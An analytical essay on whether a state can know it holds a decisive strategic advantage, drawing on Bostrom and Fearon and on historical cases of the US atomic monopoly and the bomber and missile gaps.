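# Can a State with a Decisive Strategic Advantage Know That It Has One?

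## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and what its holder would have to know

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), a book about hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. He asked whether one project to build such an AI could get far enough ahead of its competitors to dictate the future. The definition does not depend on AI, though. Bostrom's historical example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb, and the same issue arises for any state with a long lead in missiles, submarines or computing. A government can make little use of such a lead if it cannot tell whether it has one.

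Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the rivals a state faces at the time. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination also takes more than the ability to destroy. A state that could wreck every other country but would be wrecked in return does not dominate them; to do so, it would probably have to be safe from attack, now and later. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes lesser leads, in which a state might be able to win a war against all its rivals with heavy losses, or bargain from a much better position, but still be unable to impose its terms. A state with such a lead could easily mistake it for a decisive one.

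### Having it, knowing it and using it

A state can have a decisive strategic advantage without knowing it, or know it and still not act. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, blurs the difference between having an advantage and being willing to use it, because it counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has the plausible political will to use it. A terrorist group might be willing to release a plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity, but a democracy would not. This test is sensible for ranking weapons, but it is too coarse for judging what a government knew, because a government that did nothing may have been unwilling to act, unsure of its advantage, or weaker than it looked.

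Bostrom gave several reasons why a human government might hold a decisive advantage and not act on it. Each further gain is worth less to a state than the last, so states turn down bets that would only break even on average. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of expanding tenfold. Governments also follow rules that do not maximise anything, such as settling for an adequate result or refusing certain acts whatever the consequences. People who seize power together have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the remaining twenty-five. And world conquest may involve more deaths, expense and loss of standing than a government will accept, although a large enough technological lead would reduce all three.

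Bostrom also lists uncertainty as a reason for restraint. Revolutions that overthrow the old order often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, he observed, and this tends to make a government hesitate when the act is irreversible, breaks norms and has no precedent. Better information would weaken this reason but not the others. A government certain that it could dominate the world might still decline to, so restraint alone is poor evidence that a state lacked a decisive advantage or doubted that it had one.

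### Four questions

A government that wants to know whether it holds a decisive strategic advantage has to answer four questions:

1. How strong are we?
2. How strong are they?
3. What would happen if we acted?
4. How long will the lead last?

A state learns its own strength from test ranges, exercises, maintenance records and stock counts. This is the best evidence it will have on any of the four, though a weapon can work in tests and fail in combat. The state also has to ask who commands that strength. In *Superintelligence 7*, reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would control different copies. A government has the same problem if it counts its private companies' achievements as its own.

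A state depends on intelligence to judge its rivals' strength: satellite photographs, intercepted messages, agents, defectors, and whatever the rivals publish. These sources reveal more about some activities than others. Bostrom noted that a project with large facilities is easier to monitor than research that people can do at their desks, that an ordinary software company could serve as a front for a secret programme, and that intelligence agencies can be too rigid to grasp the significance of a development when outsiders see it clearly. He thought it quite possible that agencies would completely fail to recognise the approach of superintelligence.

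To estimate how long its lead will last, a state has to forecast its rival's programme, with some help from history. Bostrom compared the dates at which the superpowers reached six technologies. The nearest follower trailed the leader by very roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile, and 60 for the missile that carries several independently aimed warheads. In many of these races the follower had help from espionage and public information, and merely showing that something works encourages others to build it. Because the gaps ranged from one month to five years, they are of little use in predicting how long any particular lead will last.

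The hardest of the four things to know is what would happen if the state acted, because nobody can observe it beforehand. The state has to estimate it from war games, computer models and the record of past wars.

### Why a count of forces does not give the outcome

An inventory of what each side owns is not enough to predict the outcome of a conflict, which also depends on warning, readiness, geography, tactics, allies and the losses each side will accept. Analysts use the term "net assessment" for a comparison of how forces would perform against each other.

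Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was the stronger side by every usual measure, and he judges all three interventions failures. His verdict on Iraq is open to dispute, since the 2003 invasion did remove Saddam Hussein's government. The United States did not use everything it had in any of these wars, so they are weak evidence about what an unlimited effort could achieve. They are better evidence that the usual measures leave out how willing the weaker side is to keep fighting and how much victory is worth to the stronger side.

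The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the opposite case. Readers discussing Grace's notes argued over whether Cortés and Pizarro, who brought down empires of millions with a few hundred men, had a decisive advantage. One thought that two such victories were enough to show they did. Others replied that the Spaniards were helped by diseases they carried by accident, by taking rulers hostage, and by local rebels who joined them in large numbers. A list of Spanish advantages drawn up before the landings would not have included the diseases.

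### Second-strike capability

Since the 1950s the usual obstacle to a decisive advantage has been second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Even if a state leads in everything else, victory is not worth having if a few of its rival's weapons survive and reach its cities. In pimpale's account, retaliation requires leaders who are able and willing to order it, weapons that survive the first attack, and damage that matters to the attacker. An attacker needs to remove only one of these. It could kill the rival's leaders in a decapitation strike. It could try to destroy all or nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used, which is called a disarming strike. Or it could limit the damage from retaliation with missile defences and shelters.

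A disarming strike has to be close to perfect. If a rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of leaving none, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each weapon. Real failures would also tend to happen together, since a single leaked warning could save many weapons at once, and the size of the attacker's own arsenal does not affect how likely a leak is.

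So a state that thinks it has a decisive strategic advantage has to confirm that every enemy submarine is accounted for, that every mobile launcher is within reach, and that no officer with the authority to fire would survive an attack. These are among the facts that a nuclear state guards most closely.

### Private information and the disagreement about strength

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained why states hide such facts and why asking them does not help. He began with the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war is costly and two states that could foresee its result would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In his example, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80 and will accept nothing less, but no division of $100 gives both of them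 $80. On the same figures, no bargain is possible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4, so neither side has to be certain of victory.

Fearon gives three possible reasons why two sides' estimates conflict. Emotion may bias leaders, analysts may read the same complicated facts differently, or each side may have private information about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot observe. Only the third is compatible with full rationality. A rational government that believes it is ahead should therefore know that its estimate is suspect, because it was made without the other side's private information.

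Two governments could in principle tell each other how strong they are, but each gains by misleading the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions. It may also conceal its strength, because disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil its chance of a successful first strike. In Fearon's model, mere statements therefore carry no information, because the state under pressure always makes whichever announcement would bring the smallest demand, and its opponent, knowing this, ignores it. Costly acts such as building weapons, mobilising troops or signing alliance treaties are more believable, but a state cannot reveal every capability this way. pimpale separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret. A state whose lead rests on a secret weapon cannot prove the lead to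 anyone without losing it.

One of Fearon's cases is the Russo-Japanese war of 1904 and 1905. Many Russians derided the Japanese military, and Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who suggests this may have been because Japan had a deliberate policy of secrecy. The British, recent allies of Japan, knew its capabilities better. Japan won, though few of its senior figures seem to have been highly confident of victory.

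The historian Geoffrey Blainey had reached a related conclusion in *The Causes of War* (1973), a study of international wars since 1700. He wrote that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the first edition, quoted his description of war as "a dispute about measurements", which ends when the fighters roughly agree on who is stronger. According to Simon & Schuster, the publisher of a recent edition, Blainey found that when leaders chose war, each side usually expected to win, and that in other wars one side expected to win and the other expected at least to avoid defeat.

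Fearon corrected Blainey on two points. Blainey attributed disagreement about relative strength to national moods and the evasion of reality, but private information is enough to produce it. States that agree exactly about relative strength can also still go to war if one of them misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so whether a particular war breaks out depends partly on chance. Powell (2006) saw limits in informational explanations and put more weight on commitment, the difficulty of trusting a rival to keep a bargain later. That difficulty is worst for a state whose lead is about to expire, since nothing would hold a stronger rival to promises it made while weak.

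### How much confidence is enough

Suppose a state can either act on its supposed advantage or do nothing. Let G be what it would gain by succeeding and L what it would lose by failing, both against doing nothing, and let p be the probability of success on the evidence the state has. Acting has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

p > L / (G + L).

If the possible gain and loss are equal, any probability above one half is enough. Nuclear retaliation makes the possible loss much larger than the gain. If the loss L is 99 times the gain G, the threshold is 99G / (G + 99G), or 0.99.

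A state may have the advantage, in the sense that its attack would succeed, while its intelligence supports only 90 per cent confidence. The expected value of attacking is then 0.9G − 0.1 × 99G = −9G, an expected loss nine times the gain from success. On its own evidence, the state should not attack, even though the attack would succeed. Reaching 99 per cent confidence is harder than the nine-point difference suggests, because the odds must rise from 9:1 to 99:1. That requires new evidence that is eleven times as likely to appear if the advantage is real as if it is not.

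The threshold falls if waiting becomes dangerous. If success is worth 1, failure −99 and waiting 0, the state needs 99 per cent confidence to attack. If the government then concludes that its rival will soon overtake and dominate it, the value of waiting might drop to −50. G is now 51, L is 49, and the threshold is 0.49. A state with 90 per cent confidence would now have reason to attack when before it did not, although no fact about either side's forces has changed. A mistaken belief about how long the lead will last could therefore start a war by itself. pimpale argues that a holder nearly certain of success would have good reason to take the first workable chance, before competitors catch up. That is right for a holder who is nearly certain, but near-certainty is hard to reach.

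Only some of Bostrom's other reasons for restraint fit into this calculation. If success would still involve heavy losses, G is smaller and the threshold is higher. But the calculation can't account for an absolute refusal to kill millions of people.

### Missed and imagined advantage

A government can misjudge its advantage in two ways. It has a missed advantage when it holds a large lead but does not believe that it does. It has an imagined advantage when it believes it has a decisive lead, but the lead does not exist or would not decide the contest. The Russians who scorned Japan in 1904 had an imagined advantage. Private information contributes to both errors, because a weak rival can cause a missed advantage by bluffing, and a strong rival can cause an imagined one by hiding its forces.

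A state that misses a real advantage loses at most G, while a state that acts on an imaginary one loses L. If L is many times G, a careful government will accept missing many real advantages to avoid acting on an imaginary one, so a government that misses its advantage may still have judged poor evidence soundly.

Historians can establish that a government miscounted its rival's weapons much more easily than that it misjudged how an attack would go. Archives that open decades later may show how many missiles the rival had and what the government believed at the time, but they cannot show how an attack that nobody launched would have gone.

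## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that during these years and for some time afterwards, the United States may have had a decisive advantage or been in a position to achieve one. Whether it had one depends on the bombs and bombers it owned in a given year, and whether it could have achieved one depends on what it might have built with an all-out effort. The government has since declassified many of its papers from the period, and they show that its own officials knew little about what it had or what it could have built.

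### The size of the stockpile

The Department of Energy (1993) released the year-by-year size of the stockpile after more than four decades of secrecy:

| Year | Atomic bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

The earliest stockpile figures are approximate, partly because nobody kept an official tally before 1947, according to *The Formative Years 1947-1950*, Steven Rearden's official history for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It was also unclear what to count, because crews had to assemble each handmade bomb, which weighed about 10,000 pounds, from a nuclear core and a set of other parts. In June 1947 there were cores for 13 bombs and other parts for 29. David Lilienthal, who chaired the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, later recalled that it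 had inherited only one bomb that would probably work when it took over the weapons programme in January 1947. The retrospective count for the summer of 1946 is nine.

President Truman seems not to have known the size of the atomic stockpile until 3 April 1947, when Lilienthal told him at a White House briefing that there were roughly a dozen cores, some of them apparently not fully operable. Lilienthal noted that the news came as "quite a shock". By then the United States had been the sole atomic power for about twenty months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were working from production schedules by December 1947 at the latest, when they set a requirement of 400 bombs by January 1953.

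In September 1945, military planners listed 66 Soviet cities and allotted each between one and six bombs, for a total of 204, according to Business Insider's *In 1945, The Pentagon Estimated That 204 Atomic Bombs Could Destroy The Soviet Union*. This was an estimate of how many bombs they would need, so it does not prove that they were ignorant of the stockpile. The first joint war plan, drawn up in 1946 when the United States had nine bombs, is stronger evidence that they were. The plan called for answering a Soviet attack on American allies with 196 bombs on 20 urban centres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*.

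Congress knew even less. In a speech in Detroit in January 1949, Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). He said that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. That July, as chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, he urged the Secretary of Defense to expand production but admitted that neither he nor his committee had seen the stockpile figures.

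Even the people with access to the numbers made mistakes with them. In June 1949 the Joint Chiefs approved one target for fissionable material and another for bombs. Because designs had improved, the bombs would have used far less material than the Joint Chiefs were asking for. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's history recounts that the committee that passed these targets to the Atomic Energy Commission noticed the discrepancy and decided not to mention it. Most of the committee's members ranked below the Joint Chiefs, who never found out about the mistake.

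Knowing the number of bombs was also not enough to determine their military value. In the spring of 1948, the United States tested new designs in the Pacific, one of which yielded 49 kilotons, more than twice as much as the standard bomb. The stockpile that summer was 50 bombs. Truman had heard in May that he could expect more powerful bombs and more of them. "Why, that's enough to wipe out a good part of the world," he said, according to CrimeReads, which draws on Lilienthal's diary.

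### The forecast and the test

In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably test a bomb by mid-1950 but that the most probable date was mid-1953. A year later, the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) gave the same most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, about six weeks after that estimate. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

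Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, gives several reasons for the error. Soviet security was exceptionally tight. The CIA's analysts concentrated on Soviet intentions and treated the atomic question as marginal. They did not use some of their own agency's intelligence, such as details from its clandestine officers about the production in eastern Germany of distilled calcium, which the Soviet programme needed to make uranium metal. They also did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, which would explain only part of an error of almost four years.

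The Air Force did much better at detecting the test. An atomic explosion in the atmosphere throws up radioactive debris, which the wind can carry for thousands of miles. In 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, had made the air arm responsible for finding this debris, and by the spring of 1949 aircraft with special filters were making routine flights over the North Pacific. On 3 September one of them flew from Japan to Alaska, where technicians put its filters under a Geiger counter and found radioactivity. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural causes such as earthquakes had produced the previous 111.

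On 9 September Hillenkoetter reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" to Truman. Further flights collected more air, and chemists at a contractor, Tracerlab, and at the Los Alamos laboratory separately analysed the debris. The Los Alamos group concluded that most of the radioactivity came from fission products probably no more than a month old. The Navy found traces in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, D.C. The Americans warned the British that the air mass would pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft sampled it too. Meteorologists then traced the winds backwards. The Air Force concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August, and Truman announced an atomic explosion on 23 September. According to History News Network, officials in Moscow were evidently shocked, since they had no idea that the United States could detect a test.

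Air sampling of this kind can establish that a test took place, roughly when and where, and what the bomb contained. It could not have given warning of the test, because a weapons programme produces no bomb debris until it explodes something. Clean filters in August 1949 were equally consistent with a Soviet bomb that was four years away and one that was already finished. Analysts also could not tell from the debris how many more bombs the Soviet Union had or how fast it could make them. If the Soviet Union had tested a year earlier, before the sampling flights became routine, the United States might have continued to believe it had a monopoly after losing it.

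### What an atomic attack would have done

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs to evaluate how the planned atomic attack would affect the Soviet war effort. They gave the job to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) covers the opening phase of a war plan called TROJAN, in which American bombers would answer a Soviet attack by striking 70 cities in about 30 days. The strikes would use up most of the stockpile, which was somewhere between its mid-1948 size of 50 bombs and its 1949 size of 170.

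Harmon and his fellow officers assumed that every bomb in the plan reached its target, because the Joint Chiefs had reserved the chances of delivery for a separate study. They also assumed a circular error of 3,000 feet, meaning that half the bombs would explode within that distance of the aiming point. They had hoped to work out which factories each bomb would destroy, but they lacked up-to-date information for most of the cities. Instead, they estimated what share of the Soviet urban area the bombs would damage and assumed that industry as a whole would be damaged in proportion. They supplemented this estimate with studies of seven industries, and acknowledged that the precision of their percentages was unrealistic.

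On these assumptions, the attack would temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. The oil industry was the most vulnerable. The officers estimated at least a 70 per cent chance that the attack would wreck three-quarters of Soviet refining capacity and all production of high-octane aviation fuel. Electricity generation would be almost unaffected.

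The officers judged that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate or loosen the leadership's hold on the country. They expected most Soviet people to see the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreigners and to become more willing to fight. They also thought the bombing would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Fuel shortages would cripple it later, but the officers could not say when, because that depended largely on how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored. They still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war machine, and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending".

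A detail in the officers' report suggests that the government was far from a proper net assessment. They relied on an estimate of Soviet war plans by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which served the Joint Chiefs. Nobody had told the committee the timing, scale or effectiveness of the planned atomic attacks, so it had predicted the course of a war without accounting for the attacks.

The Air Force disputed the findings, arguing that the officers had left out fire damage and that an average of 30 to 40 per cent was misleading because the bombers would aim at the most important industries. The first objection has some merit, since the officers assumed that fire would reach about as far as blast. The Joint Chiefs regarded the judgements about Soviet morale as informed opinion that nobody could firmly evaluate. General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, found the whole report "maddeningly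 ambiguous".

The separate study of delivery went to the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a new body of analysts serving the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense. Disagreements between the services over what to test helped delay the study's start until September 1949. The group's director, Lieutenant General John Hull, briefed Truman on 23 January 1950. The group expected the United States to lose 30 to 50 per cent of its bombers, partly because it had no reliable intelligence on Soviet air defences and partly because American crews had never shown that they could evade them. The attack in the current war plan was possible only in theory, because there were too few secure overseas bases, too little aviation fuel at them and too little capacity for aerial refuelling.

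Harmon and colleagues had calculated that if only half the bombs reached their targets, the share of the Soviet urban area suffering any damage would fall from 35 to 18 per cent. Bomber losses are not the same as bomb losses, since some aircraft would be lost on the way home, but the two studies together suggest a much weaker attack than either the Air Force or the planners of 1946 had promised.

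Truman had asked for this information in April 1949, after an Air Force briefing on its bombing plans. The new Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, did not tell him until October that the Harmon report was finished, and his advisers then persuaded him to wait for the companion study. He got his answer at a briefing nearly five months after the monopoly had ended, and even then it was open to interpretation. According to an eyewitness quoted in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's history, Johnson left the briefing convinced that the analysts had endorsed the B-36, the Air Force's newest bomber, and Truman snapped that they had said the opposite.

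### How long the lead would last

In July 1948 Hillenkoetter wrote to Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in five years. It tested one less than fourteen months later. In July 1949, less than two months before the test, the agencies still expected the monopoly to last about four more years. Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months", but he was measuring from mid-1950, a date he had called "remotely possible". One senator called the error "a very bad mis-estimate".

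The expectation that the monopoly would last five more years made slow bomb production look safe. Truman was shocked to learn how few bombs he had, yet in April 1947 he reaffirmed an order to keep production at its current rate. The Joint Chiefs set a target of 400 bombs by January 1953, about six months before the expected Soviet test. The estimate may not have caused either decision, since shortages of ore and skilled staff also held production back.

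The Soviet government tried to keep the United States uncertain about its atomic capability. It hid its bomb project to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own. After Truman announced the Soviet test, the Soviet government did not acknowledge it and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. This fits Fearon's account of why states conceal or exaggerate their strength, because the Soviet Union gained from understating its strength before the test and overstating it afterwards.

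American analysts had overestimated how long the monopoly would last, and they now underestimated how long American superiority would outlast it. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and bring its bombers home. Burr observes that this estimate had little to do with the facts, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

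### The argument over preventive war

Bostrom described two ways the United States could have tried to turn its monopoly into lasting control. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to attack the industry behind any rival's atomic programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. According to Bostrom, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured such an approach. Or it could have used its arsenal to bargain for a strong international authority that would hold the only atomic weapons. The United States proposed a milder version of this in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

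The case for an ultimatum rested on timing. Until the Soviet Union had a bomb, it could not retaliate in kind, so failure would be less dangerous and the United States needed less confidence before acting. Once the Soviet Union had one, the opportunity might never return. Some American commanders also thought their own side was too timid about the weapon. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, told Forrestal in late 1948 that the Russians frightened Western Europe with talk of the Red Army while the United States had something far more terrifying, "which we are apt to underestimate". Forrestal noted that Winston Churchill agreed. Clay was in effect describing an advantage the United States had overlooked, although he meant the bomb's power to frighten and was not proposing an attack.

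Threats had not impressed the Soviet government so far. In September 1945 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb "out of my hip pocket". Molotov joked about it. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, his point was that Byrnes could not use the threat. The United States had two bombs at the end of that year, so an ultimatum would have been largely a bluff, and the United States could not have proved otherwise by revealing its stockpile.

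The case against a decisive American advantage began with the strength of the Red Army. Readers of Katja Grace's notes on Bostrom's book debated this point. One suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was recovering. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would only have encouraged it to overrun the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's judgement supports the reply. Even assuming that every bomb reached its target, the committee thought that attacks on 70 cities would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its advance.

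The United States probably did not have a decisive advantage in any year of the monopoly. In 1946 it had too few bombs to do what its planners wanted. In 1949 it had many more, but its own analysts doubted that its bombers could deliver them or that a successful attack would make the Soviet Union give in. Holding the advantage would also have required more than destroying cities. The government's stated war aims included ending Soviet domination of other countries and leaving no regime in Russia strong enough to wage aggressive war. Harmon and colleagues described the air offensive as only part of what defeating the Soviet Union would require.

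The claim that the United States could have achieved a decisive advantage is harder to dismiss. Harmon and colleagues evaluated only one plan, for using the bombs then available in a war started by the Soviet Union. They did not consider a surprise attack, or a campaign lasting several years while the United States kept producing bombs. The stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 170 in two years without an all-out effort, even though the Atomic Energy Commission had needed more than a year just to restore its run-down plants. With an all-out effort from 1945, the United States might have had several hundred bombs by 1949.

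Even with more bombs and better bombers, the United States would have needed to know where to attack. Bostrom's harder option depended on destroying rival atomic programmes. Three months before the Soviet test, Harmon and colleagues reported that the United States knew too little about Soviet atomic sites to assign them any of the bombs it had reserved for such targets. They also had no evidence that the attack on the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet programme by chance.

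The period Bostrom describes as "for some time thereafter" may matter more than the monopoly itself. The American lead in weapons was much larger after the monopoly than during it. The United States had 438 bombs in 1951 and 841 in 1952, while the Soviet Union was only beginning to accumulate its own. But by then the Soviet Union might have responded to an American attack by dropping an atomic bomb on Britain, where most of the American medium bombers were to be based.

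## The missile gap and the Berlin crisis, 1955 to 1963

In the second half of the 1950s the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range bombers and missiles, but many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking it, first in bombers and then in missiles. They missed the American advantage almost entirely because they overestimated Soviet strength. Satellite photographs had corrected most of the error by September 1961, when a White House official worked out how a surprise attack might disarm the Soviet Union.

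### The bomber gap

In July 1955, ten new Soviet jet bombers, known in the West as Bisons, flew past the reviewing stand at an air display at Tushino airfield in Moscow. They turned round out of sight and flew past again with eight more. Observers thought they had seen 28 aircraft, but there were only 18, and Western analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have 800 by 1960.

President Eisenhower doubted the projection but had no evidence against it, so he agreed to develop the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. In July 1956 an early U-2 flight photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases. A National Intelligence Estimate of November 1957 projected that the Soviet Union would have 150 to 250 of the bombers by 1958 and more than 600 by the mid-1960s. But the U-2 had photographed the entire fleet, and there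 were no Bisons at the other bases.

Multiplying the number of aircraft at one base by the number of bases gives an accurate total only if the aircraft are spread evenly. Suppose all 30 bombers were at one of six bases. Analysts would estimate 180 bombers from photographs of that base and none from photographs of any other. The errors would cancel out over many flights, but no single flight would give an estimate close to 30.

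In April 1958 Sherman Kent of the CIA reported that Bison production seemed to be winding down. The Air Force replied that three factories might be sending bombers to bases that no American had photographed. U-2 flights could easily have tested this, but Eisenhower had stopped them after a Soviet protest. The CIA had by then begun training British pilots to fly the U-2, which would let the United States deny responsibility. In December 1959 one of them photographed a suspected factory and a suspected base and found neither the bombers nor the capacity to build them. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the original Bison, which could not attack the United States and then reach a friendly airfield. The United States had meanwhile built more than 2,000 medium bombers and almost 750 heavy ones, partly because it had overestimated the Soviet fleet.

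### Forecasts of Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". That year the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts advising Eisenhower, overestimated Soviet missile strength. US intelligence agencies were more cautious at first. In December 1957 they expected up to ten prototype intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Eight months later they wrote that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

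By 1960 the U.S. intelligence agencies disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record each agency's 1960 forecasts. The table compares these with the other estimates for 1961 and the number historians now accept.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joint estimate, August 1958 (what Soviet industry could achieve by 1961 or 1962) | 500 |
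| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 |

The forecasts for mid-1963 were even further apart: 700 from the Air Force, 400 from the CIA and 200 from the Army and Navy. The June 1961 figure comes from the military writer John D. Gresham. He writes that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense from January 1961, wanted to build enough new ICBMs to match the Soviet force, so a higher estimate of Soviet missiles was an argument for more American ones. General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, pressed for about 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the United States eventually built. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had the opposite incentive.

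The estimates fit these interests, but interests cannot explain the whole error, since even the Army and Navy's forecast was about twelve times too high. The agencies also had very little evidence. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) explained that it based its bomber estimates on good information about production and military units, but that its missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and on what it knew of Soviet military thinking. It found it hard to establish even the current number of missiles, and had to base its forecasts on that uncertain number.

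Politicians then made the estimates a public issue. Senator John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the "missile gap" from 1958. According to McNamara, Kennedy had received the Air Force's inflated figures from Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Eisenhower had better information but would not use it in public because he wanted to keep the U-2 flights secret. He arranged official briefings for Kennedy in July 1960, and Kennedy kept talking about the gap. Historians still disagree about how much Kennedy knew. In February 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy became president, McNamara told reporters that if there was a gap, it was in America's favour.

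### What an empty photograph proves

The U-2 flights found no sign of a large missile force, but they had covered only part of the Soviet Union. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force argued that the missiles were in the parts the flights had missed. In August 1960, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite, and it could now photograph much more of the country without sending pilots over it. McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had both believed in the gap, studied the satellite photographs in January 1961. They saw no launchers for the first Soviet ICBM, which were so large that they should have been easy to spot.

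The strength of the evidence from photographs that show no launchers depends on how the launchers would have been arranged. Suppose a large force would occupy ten sites, each placed independently of the rest, and the photographs cover half the area where the sites could be. Each site has a one-half chance of being missed, so the chance that all ten are missed is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that if the force were very small, the photographs would never show a launcher. An analyst who initially thinks a large force is nine times as likely as a small one should, after seeing no launchers, think a small force is more than a hundred times as likely as a large one.

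The calculation fails if the sites are not independent. If all ten are in one region, and the photographs either cover that region or miss it, the chance of seeing none is one half. After seeing none, the same analyst should still think a large force more than four times as likely as a small one. The bomber analysts had also treated clustered weapons as if they were spread out, but they happened to photograph the cluster and so estimated too many.

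Concealment also weakens the inference. If analysts can recognise only one in five of the sites they photograph, each site has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, and the chance of missing all ten rises from 0.1 per cent to about 35 per cent. If the Soviet Union knew which areas the satellites had covered and built only in the others, finding no sites in the photographs would be no evidence that none existed. LeMay's objection was therefore reasonable in principle. To answer it, the agencies had to know what a launch site looked like and where the Soviet Union was likely to build one.

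### The estimate of September 1961

On 21 September 1961 the US intelligence agencies issued National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61, now available as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They had found that installations elsewhere closely resembled the launch pads at the Soviet test range. They had positively identified three ICBM complexes, all under construction, and suspected two more. According to Gresham, some of the information in the estimate came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet citizen who spied for the West and whom the Soviet Union later executed.

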